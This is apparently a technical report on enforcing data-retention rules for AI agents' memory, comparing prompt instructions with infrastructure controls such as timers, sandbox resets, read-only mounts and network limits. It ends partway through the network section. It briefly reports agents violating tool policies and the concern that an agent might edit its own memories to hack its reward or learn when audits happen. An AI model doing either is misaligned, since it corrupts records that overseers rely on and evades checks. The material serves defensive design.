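# Memory Retention Rules for AI Agents: Instructions the Agent Follows versus Limits the Environment Enforces

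## What a retention rule is and who carries it out

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to work towards a goal. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives a similar definition. Some agents work for days or weeks and keep records of what they have seen and done. A retention rule sets what the agent may store, how long it may keep a record, who may read the record and when it must be deleted. The operator, the company or person that deploys the agent, can write such a rule as an instruction and trust the agent to follow it. The operator can also build the rule into the surrounding software, so that it applies whatever the agent does.

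Data protection is one common reason for a retention rule. The law firm Pearl Cohen, summarizing the Spanish guide, lists strict retention periods among the measures it recommends for agent memory.

### How an agent keeps records

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It can use only its training and the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can process at once. Software around the model fills that window with standing instructions (the system prompt), the task and the results of earlier steps. The same software carries out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file or sending a message. A run is the work from the arrival of a task to its result. In the simplest design, as *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the agent takes a task, reasons, calls its tools, answers and resets.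 It loses whatever it learned during the run.

An agent has memory when someone adds a persistent store, which is a folder or database that outlasts the run, and arranges for some of its contents to return to the context window later. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) uses close to the simplest version, a folder with one text file for events and another for general facts. After each reset, the system prompt contains the facts in full but only a one-line summary of each event. From the second session onward, the folder holds whatever the agent last wrote there.

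Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, reduces the use of a store to two lines:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input xₜ, such as a customer's message. The function R retrieves the relevant records from memory Mₜ. The model π then chooses an action aₜ based on the input, those records and the current goals gₜ. Afterwards, the function U updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback oₜ and any reward signal rₜ. U appends, summarizes, merges and deletes records. A retention rule is a restriction on U and R, and it matters a good deal whether the model performs those functions itself, through tool calls, or a separate program performs them.

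When a well-built system writes a record, it rejects trivial material, puts dates and names into a standard form, merges duplicates and attaches a time and a source. Many stores also compute an embedding of each record, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. They then return the records whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. Other stores are ordinary databases that the agent searches by field.

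Deletion is hard because memory stores accumulate records derived from other records. Du gives the example of a support agent that has handled hundreds of returns and condenses them into a general statement that customers whose goods arrived damaged within seven days qualify for an express replacement. That statement names nobody, but a summary of one customer's complaint does, and the summary survives if the operator deletes only the original note. Ding and colleagues found that the usual methods of forgetting also leave information behind. Some systems only lower the rank of old records, so the right query can still retrieve them. Others delete the object that the user can see but keep its summaries and embeddings. Forgetting is also studied less than retrieval. Of the 435 works in their survey, 66 deal with forgetting and 269 with retrieval.

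### Four decisions, and an example

A customer-support agent, for example, might have access to a file system where it works, a ticket system that holds the company's cases, and a memory service, which is a separate program that stores the agent's memories and handles its requests to read or write them. The memory service is the sanctioned store, where the operator intends lasting memory to be kept. The agent must not keep case details for more than 30 days. This rule covers what the agent carries forward: its memories, its files and any notes it leaves in tickets. It does not cover the tickets themselves, which the company keeps as business records under a separate schedule.

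The rule contains four decisions, and the party that makes each one can differ from the party that carries it out.

| Decision | In the example | Who may decide | What may execute the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters the store | Whether a remark about a complaint is a case detail | The operator, the customer, or the agent as it writes | The agent, by not requesting the write; a filter in the memory service |
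| How long a record stays | 30 days | The operator, often under legal advice | The agent, by looking for old notes; a timer |
| Who can read it | Whether notes on one customer may turn up in another's case | The operator or the customer | The agent, by not searching; an access check |
| How deletion happens | Whether summaries and index entries go as well | The operator | The agent, by deleting each copy it finds; a deletion job across the whole store |

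Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a memory feature of its Claude models, shows the separation between requesting a memory operation and performing it. Claude can only ask to view, create, edit, rename or delete a memory file. The operator's application carries out each request on storage that the operator controls and returns the result. In one worked example, Claude receives a customer service ticket, requests a listing of its memory directory, and then requests a file of service guidelines. The application could return an error in response to either request.

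Several parties can also share the decision. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) points out that a user, an organization or another agent may have written a given memory, and therefore calls for separate controls over who can create, approve, edit, delete, expire or share it.

A user can also make a retention decision long before the system carries it out. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who wanted an AI assistant to forget something they had told it. They sorted the material into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences, which ordinary lists of sensitive data leave out. Users of existing assistants can switch memory off, delete stored items one by one, or start a temporary chat beforehand. None of these helps much a minute after an unguarded remark. The researchers' system, FENCE,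 lets a user choose once which categories to keep out of lasting memory. A gate then keeps conversations in those categories from being stored, while the assistant can still use the information in the current conversation. The gate carries out the user's decision, but it must still identify which conversations fall under the chosen categories. The researchers' study with 15 participants examined how usable and trustworthy people found the system, not how accurately the gate identifies those conversations.

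### The rule as an instruction and as a setting

An operator could put the 30-day rule into the agent's system prompt like this:

> Do not keep case details for more than 30 days. Case details are anything that identifies a customer or describes a customer's problem. At the start of each run, check your memories, your files and the notes you have left in tickets. Delete any case details older than 30 days, and any summary that contains them.

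The same rule as a setting of the memory service might read:

```
applies_to:        records labelled "case_details"
expires_after:     30 days
clock_starts:      first recording of the detail
on_expiry:         delete record, summaries, index entries
agent_may_change:  no
```

The instruction is an agent-honored rule, which holds only if the agent follows it. It covers all three places where case details might be stored and identifies those details by meaning. But it fails if the agent skips the check, overlooks a file, or doesn't run on the day a record falls due. The setting is an infrastructure-enforced rule, which software outside the agent's control carries out. It works even when the agent is idle, but it covers only the memory service and depends on a label. If the agent attaches the labels, part of the rule is still agent-honored.

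The line about the clock affects how long information is kept. Suppose the agent records a complaint on day 1 and summarizes it on day 29. If the summary gets a fresh 30 days, the content of the complaint lasts until day 59. If the clock restarts whenever the agent reads a record, that record could last indefinitely.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes instructions from enforcement. An instruction changes the model's input and so makes some courses of action less likely, but it cannot stop a forbidden action once the agent proposes it. Under enforcement, every proposed action must go through a check before it executes. A check that the agent calls itself, and may skip, still counts as voluntary.

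Instructions vary in how well they work. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested rules on tool use in general, not memory in particular. Without the policy in its prompt, an agent made forbidden calls in over 98% of the episodes designed to provoke them. With the policy in the prompt, the figure fell to about 15% on one part of the test and 13% on the other. This is a large reduction, but those failure rates would still be too high for a privacy deadline.

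The same tests show why the two kinds of rule are better treated as ends of a range. Three outside guards, two of them general-purpose models and the third a decision model, each judged the agent's proposed calls. They let through between 10% and 17% of the violations, no better overall than the instructed agent. A guard trained for the purpose let through about 8%. The comparison with the instructed agent is not quite even, because that agent could revise its plans while the guards judged fixed proposals. Even a guard that the agent cannot bypass may misjudge a case and allow a forbidden action, whereas a timer avoids this problem because it only compares two dates.

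*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends using a hard mechanism when one exists and the policy is exactly defined. It calls a prompt in that situation a "Pretty Please" request. For vague policies, such as one against flattery, it accepts methods that are not guaranteed to work. In the 30-day rule, "30 days" is exact but "case details" is vague.

### Three ways of controlling memory

Du divides memory systems by who decides what to store, retrieve and discard, and the division helps to place real designs on the range.

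Heuristic control consists of fixed rules, such as "expire records older than d days". These are predictable and easy to debug, but they ignore context. With d set to 30, this example is the system setting above. *MemArchitect* (2026) describes a more elaborate set of fixed rules, in which a governance layer gives each record a retrievability score R that falls over time at a rate that depends on how stable the memory is. When the store becomes too repetitive, a background process deletes records with R below 0.3 and compresses those between 0.3 and 0.7 into lasting facts. The agent does not control this process. Such a formula would not satisfy the 30-day rule, because a stable record may stay above the threshold well past the deadline, and compression turns fading records into derived ones that are kept longer.

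Under prompted self-control, the model receives memory operations as tools and chooses when to use them. Du's standard case is MemGPT, in which the model calls functions to move text between its context window and two external stores. Claude's memory tool is another example. An operator can steer it with a sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction to record only information relevant to a given topic. Anthropic says that Claude "usually refuses" to write sensitive information to memory, and advises operators who want stronger guarantees to add a check that removes such data before the write. It also leaves operators to handle the expiry of old files.

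Learned control trains the model to manage its own memory. Du's survey gives the example of AgeMem, which has five operations: store, retrieve, update, summarize and discard. Training starts with demonstrations, then rewards finishing the task, and finally rewards individual memory steps. The trained system outperformed its rivals on five benchmarks, and the behaviors it learned included discarding duplicate records. However, it learned to forget what was useless for the task, while a 30-day retention rule would require deleting a customer's case history that may still be very useful on day 31. Du also worries that learned forgetting could remove safety-critical information and that individual choices are hard to explain.

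This division is based on who decides, so it does not always match the range from agent-honored to enforced. "Delete after 30 days" is a fixed rule wherever the operator puts it, but it is still agent-honored if it appears only in a prompt. Conversely, a model may be free to choose what to discard while the memory service enforces a deadline for deleting whatever remains.

### DeChant's four principles

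In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) proposes principles for making episodic memory, an agent's memory of events in which it took part, safe. Users should be able to interpret the memories, add and delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and agents should not be able to edit them.

DeChant puts interpretation first because people cannot watch everything a busy agent does and will have to rely on its records. Raw video or complete logs would often be too bulky, so DeChant accepts compressed memories as long as users can reliably query them in ordinary language.

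The reasons for adding and deleting memories include privacy, trade secrets and the agent's behavior. If agents assemble plans from past episodes, a bad episode can produce a bad plan. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner fetch sugar from the neighbor's apartment and later goes in to fetch some itself, not having understood that the owner asked first. Deleting an episode removes a possible precedent, but only if the memory can be removed cleanly, hence the demand for a detachable format. Methods for removing information from a model's trained weights are not yet reliable, and a memory spread through the weights might be just as hard to remove.

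The ban on agents editing their own memories protects the memories' accuracy. DeChant worries mainly about a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task better. If an agent's reward depends on a performance report drawn from its memory, the agent may earn more reward by altering the memory than by improving its conduct. DeChant acknowledges some tension between this ban and the requirement that users can easily change memories. Two current products, MemGPT and Claude's memory tool, do let the model rewrite what it stored earlier.

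Taken strictly, the principle bans an agent from deleting its memories, so the agent cannot carry out the prompt version of the 30-day rule. The user or the infrastructure would have to delete them instead. DeChant does not draw this conclusion about retention rules.

DeChant also argues that an agent's own history is easier to withhold from it than public facts are. An agent with internet access can look up almost anything its developers left out of its training, but not a record of its own past actions. Withholding that history could matter for safety, because an agent that remembers past audits might learn when they happen and adjust its behavior to them. The argument assumes that people control where the history is stored. The support agent's history is stored in three places, and deleting a complaint from the memory service achieves little if a copy remains in a working file or the agent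 can reopen the old ticket.

The principles set requirements but largely leave open how to meet them. DeChant's research questions include how to let some new memories influence an agent's later actions while barring others, and whether safer designs would be less useful. "Not editable by AI agents" could be implemented as a line in a system prompt or as a read-only mount, a set of files that the operating system stops the agent from changing. Only the mount would still work if the agent ignored its instructions, and some parts of a retention rule may have no equivalent safeguard.

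## What security theory says can be enforced

Security researchers faced a problem similar to retention in the early 1970s, as shared computers spread. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from reading any other data, but the program might still pass what it received to its owner. Lampson called preventing such a leak the confinement problem.

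A confined program must be memoryless, meaning it cannot keep information within itself from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect data in one call and hand them over in another. Lampson considered this condition easy to enforce in most systems of the time, and a language model with fixed weights also meets it. Storage outside the program is harder to control because one program can write there and another can read the contents much later. Lampson thought fairly simple techniques would prevent the misuse of any storage the designers had identified, but he doubted that any rigorous method could list every channel in even a moderately complex system.

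With an agent, the recipient is a later run of the same agent, and the operator wants that run to receive most of the information. The 30-day rule requires the agent to be memoryless about one kind of content from a certain date. An agent may break the rule without bad intent, by doing its job well and leaving a thorough handover note in its working folder.

Lampson's simplest sufficient rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. He rejected it as impractical. A support agent under that rule could use neither the ticket system nor the memory service. He replaced it with a transitivity rule, which requires the customer to either trust or confine any program that a confined program calls. For retention, the operator must either trust each service the agent calls to apply the 30-day rule or restrict that service too.

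### A check on every access

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamperproof, because an attacker who could alter it could disable its checks. The system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise they cannot know that it works in every case.

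One of Anderson's examples, the operating system GCOS III, failed all three requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory but suspended that check while most of the operating system ran. If the operating system was itself the monitor, people had to be able to verify it, and it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Several teams had also broken into it. Anderson concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must be tamperproof and verifiable. In the support example, a maintenance script that opens the memory service's database directly would be such a program.

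In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Under one of them, complete mediation, "every access to every object must be checked" for authority (quoted on the web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*). An agent's memory meets this standard only if every route to the stored records includes the check.

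Even then, the check has no effect on text the agent has already read. If a run loads a complaint an hour before the deadline and keeps working past it, the store can refuse the next request, but the complaint is still in the context window. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same dilemma for an owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, and cutting the user off may cause severe disruption. A retention rule needs to specify whether the run may finish or is cut off.

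Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which denies any access that has not been permitted, partly addresses the worry about unlisted channels. An operator who follows it lists the places where the agent may write and blocks the rest, instead of trying to list every forbidden place. The list can still be wrong if a permitted service stores more than its documentation describes.

Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Concentrating on mechanisms that nobody can defeat may therefore create false confidence in the whole system. For example, a flawless timer in the memory service could create false confidence if the agent also kept files elsewhere.

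### A test for what can carry over

The following test is original to this report. It applies the concern about storage and the requirement of complete mediation to an agent that runs repeatedly.

- W is the set of places that a run can write.
- P is the set of places whose contents survive the end of that run.
- R is the set of places that a later run can read.

State can carry over through W ∩ P ∩ R, the places that belong to all three sets. The environment enforces a retention rule only if a mechanism outside the agent's control governs every place in that intersection. The mechanism can apply the rule in the place itself, as a deletion timer does, or remove the place from one of the sets. A read-only mount removes it from W, and an access check removes it from R. A sandbox reset removes it from P by discarding the working environment after a run and starting the next run from a clean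 copy.

The test below is for the support agent, whose memory service has the 30-day setting and whose operator has added no other controls on the agent's notes.

| Place | W | P | R | Can state carry over? | Does the setting govern it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | yes | no | no | no | not needed |
| Memory service | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, for correctly labeled records |
| Working files | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
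| Agent's notes in tickets | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Company guidelines on a read-only mount | no | yes | yes | no | not needed |

The setting covers only one of the three places where case details can carry over, so the environment does not yet enforce the rule. A sandbox reset would clear the working files. The tickets are harder to handle because the agent needs to read and write them and the company needs to keep them. The operator could put the agent's notes in a separate field with its own timer, or hide notes older than 30 days from the agent.

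Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because each mechanism must also work. The test covers only what reaches a later run. If a law forbids the company from holding the details at all, the relevant set is the larger W ∩ P, which includes logs that no agent can read.

### Copies made by backups, people and other programs

The table assumes information stays where the agent put it. Suppose the operator backs up the memory service the night before a complaint expires. The timer deletes the complaint on schedule. Two weeks later a disk fails, the operator restores the backup, and the complaint returns, even though the agent could neither read the backup nor write to it. If the service gives restored records a new creation date, the complaint stays for another 30 days.

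People and other programs can have the same effect. A colleague may paste one of the agent's notes into a handbook the agent searches. A reporting tool may save a summary of each week's tickets to a folder the agent reads.

To include these routes, let W⁺ be W plus every place to which people or programs copy what a run wrote, and let R⁺ be R plus every place from which they copy material into something a later run can read. The operator then has to govern W⁺ ∩ P ∩ R⁺, which includes the backup. The operator can govern the backup by keeping the original date with each record and running the expiry job before the agent regains access to a restored store.

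The enlarged set follows Lampson's transitivity rule, so a program that copies the agent's records must either apply the retention rule or be restricted itself. People are harder to control this way. Anderson states that the reference monitor concept assumes other measures will identify users and physically protect storage media. A company might forbid staff to copy case notes, but that part of the rule would then depend on the staff obeying it.

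### What a monitor can enforce

Even in a place that the operator has listed, only some kinds of rule are enforceable. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a system step by step and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has only the steps so far. It has no information about future steps or about what the system would have done in other circumstances. Any policy that it enforces must therefore have this form:

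P(Π) holds if and only if p(σ) holds for every σ in Π

Here Π is the set of executions that the system can produce, σ is one execution, and p is a test on that execution alone. Once a partial execution fails the test, every continuation of it must also fail, and every execution that fails must do so after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property, meaning that it requires some specified bad thing never to happen.

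"Record r is absent from store S after day 30" is a safety property because it can be checked against a single history of the store, and any violation occurs at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone later. "Delete r eventually" is not a safety property, because in any unfinished history where r is still present, r could still be deleted later. Schneider similarly notes that a monitor cannot enforce a promise that nobody will wait forever for a resource, but that setting a maximum waiting time makes the promise a safety property.

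However, some safety properties cannot be enforced, and Schneider gives deadlines as an example. A monitor can halt the support agent on day 30, but time still passes, and r is still in the store on day 31. The monitor must therefore control the store as well as the agent. It can refuse every request to read r after the deadline, which is ordinary access control. Alternatively, it can delete r, which goes beyond the mechanisms Schneider analyzed because those only block actions and do not add their own. A memory service that can delete r can enforce the deadline whatever the agent does.

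The guarantee depends on how the operator translates the rule into events that software can recognize. Schneider discusses a policy against sending messages after reading a file. That policy works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including any deep within the system. The retention policy has the same weakness in how it defines "r". If the agent saves a paraphrase of the complaint under another label, the store can delete r on time and still contain the complaint.

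### Why one execution cannot show that a record has no influence

An operator might require not only that a record be absent, but also that the agent's later behavior not depend on it. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) explains why the second requirement is of a different kind. A trace describes one execution of a system. An ordinary property classifies individual traces as acceptable or unacceptable, while a hyperproperty classifies whole systems, each represented by the set of all traces it can produce. A hyperproperty can therefore state how one trace must relate to another.

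Their leading example is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. For every trace, the system must also contain a trace without the high-clearance commands in which low-clearance users observe the same events. Adapted to the 30-day rule, the requirement might read:

For every execution t in which the agent recorded r, there is an execution t′ in which r never existed, all other inputs are the same as in t, and the agent behaves the same as in t after day 30.

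Suppose on day 40 the agent offers a customer an express replacement, and the log shows no access to r. The agent may have based the offer on the customer's latest message, or on a summary it once wrote from r. The log fits both explanations. Telling them apart requires a comparison with executions without r, which a monitor of a single execution cannot make. Clarkson and Schneider found that every information-flow policy they investigated was a hyperproperty and not a trace property. They did not prove this for all such policies, because no formal definition of them is universally accepted.

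Randomness complicates the comparison. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. Restricting the system to always output the secret bit violates the policy, even though it only removes some of the system's choices. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and such a model could in principle produce almost any reply with or without r. A useful test would therefore compare how often each reply occurs over many paired runs. The operator would also have to repeat the test after an update, even one that only made the agent more predictable.

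A monitor can enforce independence indirectly, by enforcing a stricter policy that implies it. Schneider says this is what monitors that claim to prevent information flow actually do. For retention, the operator could discard everything the agent wrote while r was in its context window and start each run from a clean environment. If no other route existed, later behavior could not depend on r. But a stricter policy also rules out harmless behavior, and in the extreme case an operator could satisfy it by never letting the agent run.

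Full independence is probably the wrong aim for the 30-day rule. If the agent refunded a customer on day 5 because of the complaint, and the ticket records the refund, the agent should refuse a second refund on day 40. That refusal depends on r through a business record the company is entitled to keep.

### Deletion that reaches derived records

A more practical requirement is that deleting a record should also delete everything made from it. Ding and colleagues call this deletion propagation, and it is one of five invariants they think an agent should preserve when it handles lasting state. The others are authority monotonicity, scope non-expansion, provenance preservation and rollback traceability. An agent that resets after every task satisfies all five trivially, because it keeps no state. In an agent with memory, each violation is a type of failure caused by persistence itself.

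Deletion propagation can be stated as a rule that a monitor can check. Let D(r) contain r and every record derived from it, directly or through other records. The rule is that no member of D(r) remains in the store after r's deadline. This is again a safety property, provided that the store's history shows which records were made from which. Deletion propagation therefore depends on provenance, which Ding and colleagues describe as the source, the time and the transformation that produced a piece of state. Their notion of scope includes the time during which a record may be used, so a summary that outlives its source would seem to expand that scope.

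Software can record the links between each new record and its sources without the model's cooperation if it treats everything in the context window as a source of whatever the agent writes next. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a precedent, the ADEPT system, which labeled each new file with the highest secrecy level among the data that went into it. A similar system for retention would give each new record the earliest expiry date among its sources.

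This method deletes too much. Suppose the agent has a complaint in its context window when it notes that a courier no longer delivers on Saturdays. The note expires with the complaint, although it contains no case details. Linking notes only to the records that contributed to them would avoid this, but someone or something must then judge whether the complaint contributed to the note. If the agent makes that judgment, deletion propagation is partly agent-honored.

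### The case for relying on the agent

Some rules, such as "keep nothing that identifies the customer", depend on what a note means. A note about the lighthouse keeper who returned a left-handed guitar contains no name, address or order number, but it probably identifies one person. Whether it does depends on what its readers already know. Schneider's formal policies need a test that a computer can evaluate at every step, and matching that test to an informal requirement can require a detailed understanding of the system. A second language model could serve as the test, but it would misjudge some cases, as the guards in *AgentPolicyForge* did. The agent has read the whole conversation, while a filter may receive only the finished note. The agent can also rewrite the note to keep the lesson about packing guitars and leave out the customer, whereas expiry by inheritance would delete both.

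A compliant agent also applies the rule in places the operator forgot to list, and Lampson's doubts about listing every channel give good reason to expect such places. If the operator connects a new calendar tool, an instruction that covers all notes applies to it the same day, whereas a timer doesn't cover the tool until somebody configures it. An agent that never writes a detail down also leaves nothing for backups, colleagues or reporting tools to copy.

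Security theory also allows for rules that machines don't enforce. Saltzer and Schroeder accept that contracts or a code of ethics may provide some of the protection a system needs. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they gain access, which leaves room for human judgment about whether they need that access. Companies trust employees with confidential files on much the same basis.

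But an outsider cannot verify that the agent complied. Lampson pointed out that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, while one that leaks data generally leaves no sign. An agent that deleted every copy of a complaint and one that overlooked a copy can behave identically for months. Inspectors can search the places they know about, but they would not know to look in the unlisted places where the agent has its advantage.

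The agent also falls short of the standards for a reference monitor. A large language model has billions of parameters, and no one can analyze it as completely as Anderson required. The agent is not tamperproof either, since the customer's messages enter the same context window as the rule and can affect how the agent applies it. Testing provides only limited assurance. Anderson argues that when testers fail to break into a system, they have learned only that its security is unknown. That judgment concerned deliberate attackers and is too harsh for ordinary forgetfulness, where a low failure rate over many realistic runs is real evidence of reliability. But a low failure rate is not enough for a deadline that must hold for every customer.

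The reply is strongest where a verifiable mechanism could replace the instruction, as with a rule about the age of a labeled record. It is much weaker against an instruction about what identifies a customer, because no timer or access check can replace that. The operator's list of places can't be fully verified either, since nobody can prove from outside that it is complete. An operator who removed the instruction because it was unverifiable would have no protection in any places missing from the list.

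## Deployed systems: resets, read-only files and network limits

Agent products already contain mechanisms that remove places from W (the places a run can write), P (the places that survive the run) or R (the places a later run can read). Developers built most of these mechanisms to stop an agent from damaging a computer or leaking secrets, but they also limit what the agent can keep. Coding agents are the clearest examples because they run programs they have written and need a confined environment for that. A support agent could work in the same kind of environment.

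That environment is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of programs with its own view of a computer's files, network and other programs. It shares the computer's kernel, the part of the operating system that handles every request to open a file or make a connection. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware.

### Sandbox resets

A reset takes four steps:

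1. The host, meaning the software outside the sandbox, starts the environment from an image, a fixed set of files that holds the operating system and the tools.
2. The agent's changes go into a temporary layer on top of the image. A program that opens a file gets the copy in the layer if there is one, and otherwise the copy in the image.
3. When the run ends, the host exports the approved outputs.
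4. The host destroys the layer. The next run starts from the same image with an empty layer.

A reset shrinks P without anyone having to list the places it covers, because destroying the layer destroys every log and cache in it, including those the operator didn't know about. A reset doesn't change W or R, so during the run the agent can still write to anything it can reach outside the sandbox.

Vibe Code Web is a coding agent from the French company Mistral. According to Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle*, the service creates a sandbox for each session, copies a repository (a project's files and their change history) into it, and deletes the sandbox when the session stops, times out or fails. Commits the agent has pushed to the hosting service GitHub survive, as does the session history, for a period that depends on the customer's plan. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* calls the branch (a separate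 line of changes) or the pull request (a proposal to merge a branch) "the durable output".

The repository therefore belongs to W, P and R. If the agent commits a handover note that quotes a complaint, the complaint will still be in the repository when the next session starts in a new sandbox. Deleting the note in a later commit doesn't fully remove it, because Git, the program that manages the repository, keeps earlier versions in the history.

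How much of a retention rule a reset enforces depends on the export step, and products differ in who approves the outputs. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user sees the agent's answer and a list of file changes before opening a pull request, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. The user can therefore notice the complaint before it enters the repository. In the hosted sandboxes that OpenAI offers to developers, the service publishes the files under `/workspace/outputs` after each turn as unchangeable copies, which the developer's application can download even after the sandbox is gone. Because the service selects files by location, the agent can export a complaint by saving it in that folder. The copy is then in P, but a later run can read it only if the application supplies it as an input.

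A reset also has to happen before the deadline. Mistral ends every session after 24 hours at most, or after 3 hours of waiting for a reply. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes stay alive between turns while connected. After an hour without activity or a keep-alive signal, OpenAI may delete the sandbox, but it doesn't promise to do so at that moment. An agent that worked for five weeks in one connected session could therefore keep a complaint in its files past day 30 without a reset. To avoid this, the application would have to delete the session itself and start another.

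### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment's disk, and sometimes of its memory and running programs. For retention, it matters whether the agent worked in the environment before the host saved the copy.

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that every cloud session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, gets a fresh virtual machine. The first time a user starts a session in an environment, a setup script installs the software the project needs. Anthropic saves the disk before Claude begins work and starts later sessions from that copy, so software that Claude installs during a session does not carry over to other sessions. Anthropic rebuilds the copy after roughly seven days, or sooner if the user changes the script or the list of permitted network hosts. Codex's cloud version also saves the result of its setup script, for up to 12 hours, and on business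 plans everyone with access to the environment shares the saved copy.

Such a snapshot contains nothing from earlier runs unless the setup script fetches it. Suppose the script downloads the company's support handbook on day 29, after a colleague has pasted a complaint into it. Another colleague removes the complaint on day 30, but new Claude Code sessions may still receive it from the snapshot until about day 36. The operator can edit the script to force an earlier rebuild, or keep the handbook out of the setup.

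A snapshot taken after the agent has worked preserves the layer that a reset would destroy. Blaxel, a company that sells sandboxes for agents, advertises a standby mode that keeps the files, memory and running programs and resumes them in 25 milliseconds. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* lists snapshots among a sandbox's features, and OpenAI gives the example of work that pauses for human review and then continues in the same workspace. Both features help with long tasks, but a complaint saved in a working file on day 1 is still there when the agent resumes on day 40. If the snapshot includes memory, even a complaint that the agent never saved to disk can return, because a running program may still hold it. A deletion timer inside the sandbox wouldn't run during the pause, so the timer belongs outside. The operator also has to give the snapshot an expiry date no later than the earliest deletion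 deadline of any record in it.

A conversation can outlast the disk of the machine it ran on. Anthropic reclaims a cloud session's virtual machine after the session has been idle for some time. If the user reopens the session, Claude Code gets a new machine and the old conversation history, but most running background work is lost. A complaint quoted in that history can then return to the context window. The contents of the context window are lost at the end of a run only if the product doesn't save the conversation and reload it later. Claude Code users can remove the conversation by deleting the session.

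### Read-only mounts

When an agent edits a file, a program requests write access from the kernel on its behalf. If the file is on a read-only mount, the kernel returns an error, which the agent receives as the result of its tool call. This happens whether the request comes from a text editor, a shell command or a script the agent has just written, because they all open files through the same kernel. Anthropic describes this as a feature of Claude Code's sandbox, whose limits also apply to any program that a command starts.

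The kernel blocks writes to the files only while the mount stays read-only. On Linux, a program with enough administrative privilege can remount them as writable, so the agent and every tool that accepts commands from it must run without that privilege. The operator must also make sure the files aren't available at a second, writable path.

Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers, can make an agent's memory read-only. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each memory store appears in the sandbox as a directory. The developer attaches it as `read_write`, the default, or as `read_only`, which makes the filesystem reject any write. The directory above the stores is also read-only, so the agent can't create a store of its own there. The developer can also attach up to 4,096 characters of instructions to each store. The same configuration can therefore combine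 an agent-honored rule, such as "Never add case details here" in the instructions, with an infrastructure-enforced one, such as `read_only`.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests sharing one read-only store across an organization and giving each user a writable one. For the support agent, the shared store could hold the company's guidelines, and each customer could have a separate store. The agent could not add case details to the guidelines. If only one customer's store were attached for a run, the agent also could not reach another customer's notes, so those notes would be outside R for that run.

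The arrangement is weaker when developers host the sandbox themselves. A worker program then downloads a copy of each store into the sandbox and keeps it in sync, instead of mounting the store live. Whether a write to a read-only store fails may therefore depend on how the developer has set up the worker and the sandbox. A developer who relies on the read-only setting should try such a write and check that it fails and leaves the original unchanged.

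A read-only mount stops the agent from writing to a file but doesn't change what the file holds or whether the agent can read it. If the file already contains a complaint, later runs can read it until somebody other than the agent deletes it. Archiving a store in Managed Agents makes it read-only and also prevents new sessions from attaching it, so they can't read it. The company still holds the data.

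Instruction files need the same protection as memory. Claude Code reads project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and Codex uses one called AGENTS.md. An agent that can edit such a file can leave a note for every later run. Both products protect some files inside an otherwise writable workspace:

- Codex's default sandbox makes the directories `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Since `.git` contains the repository's history, a sandboxed command can't commit a note to it.
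- Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its settings, its hooks (scripts that it runs automatically) and several other files from which it loads configuration or code. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit these files could grant itself more permissions.

The project instruction file is on neither list. In Claude Code, an operator can add CLAUDE.md to the sandbox's `denyWrite` setting, but the sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in Edit tool runs outside the sandbox and needs its own permission rule.

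### Network limits

Destroying a sandbox doesn't delete a note that the agent has already sent to another computer, so the operator also has to restrict network access. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux does this with a network namespace, a separate set of network connections that the kernel provides to a group of programs. This namespace has no direct connection to the outside, so programs can reach other computers only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested host against an allowlist.

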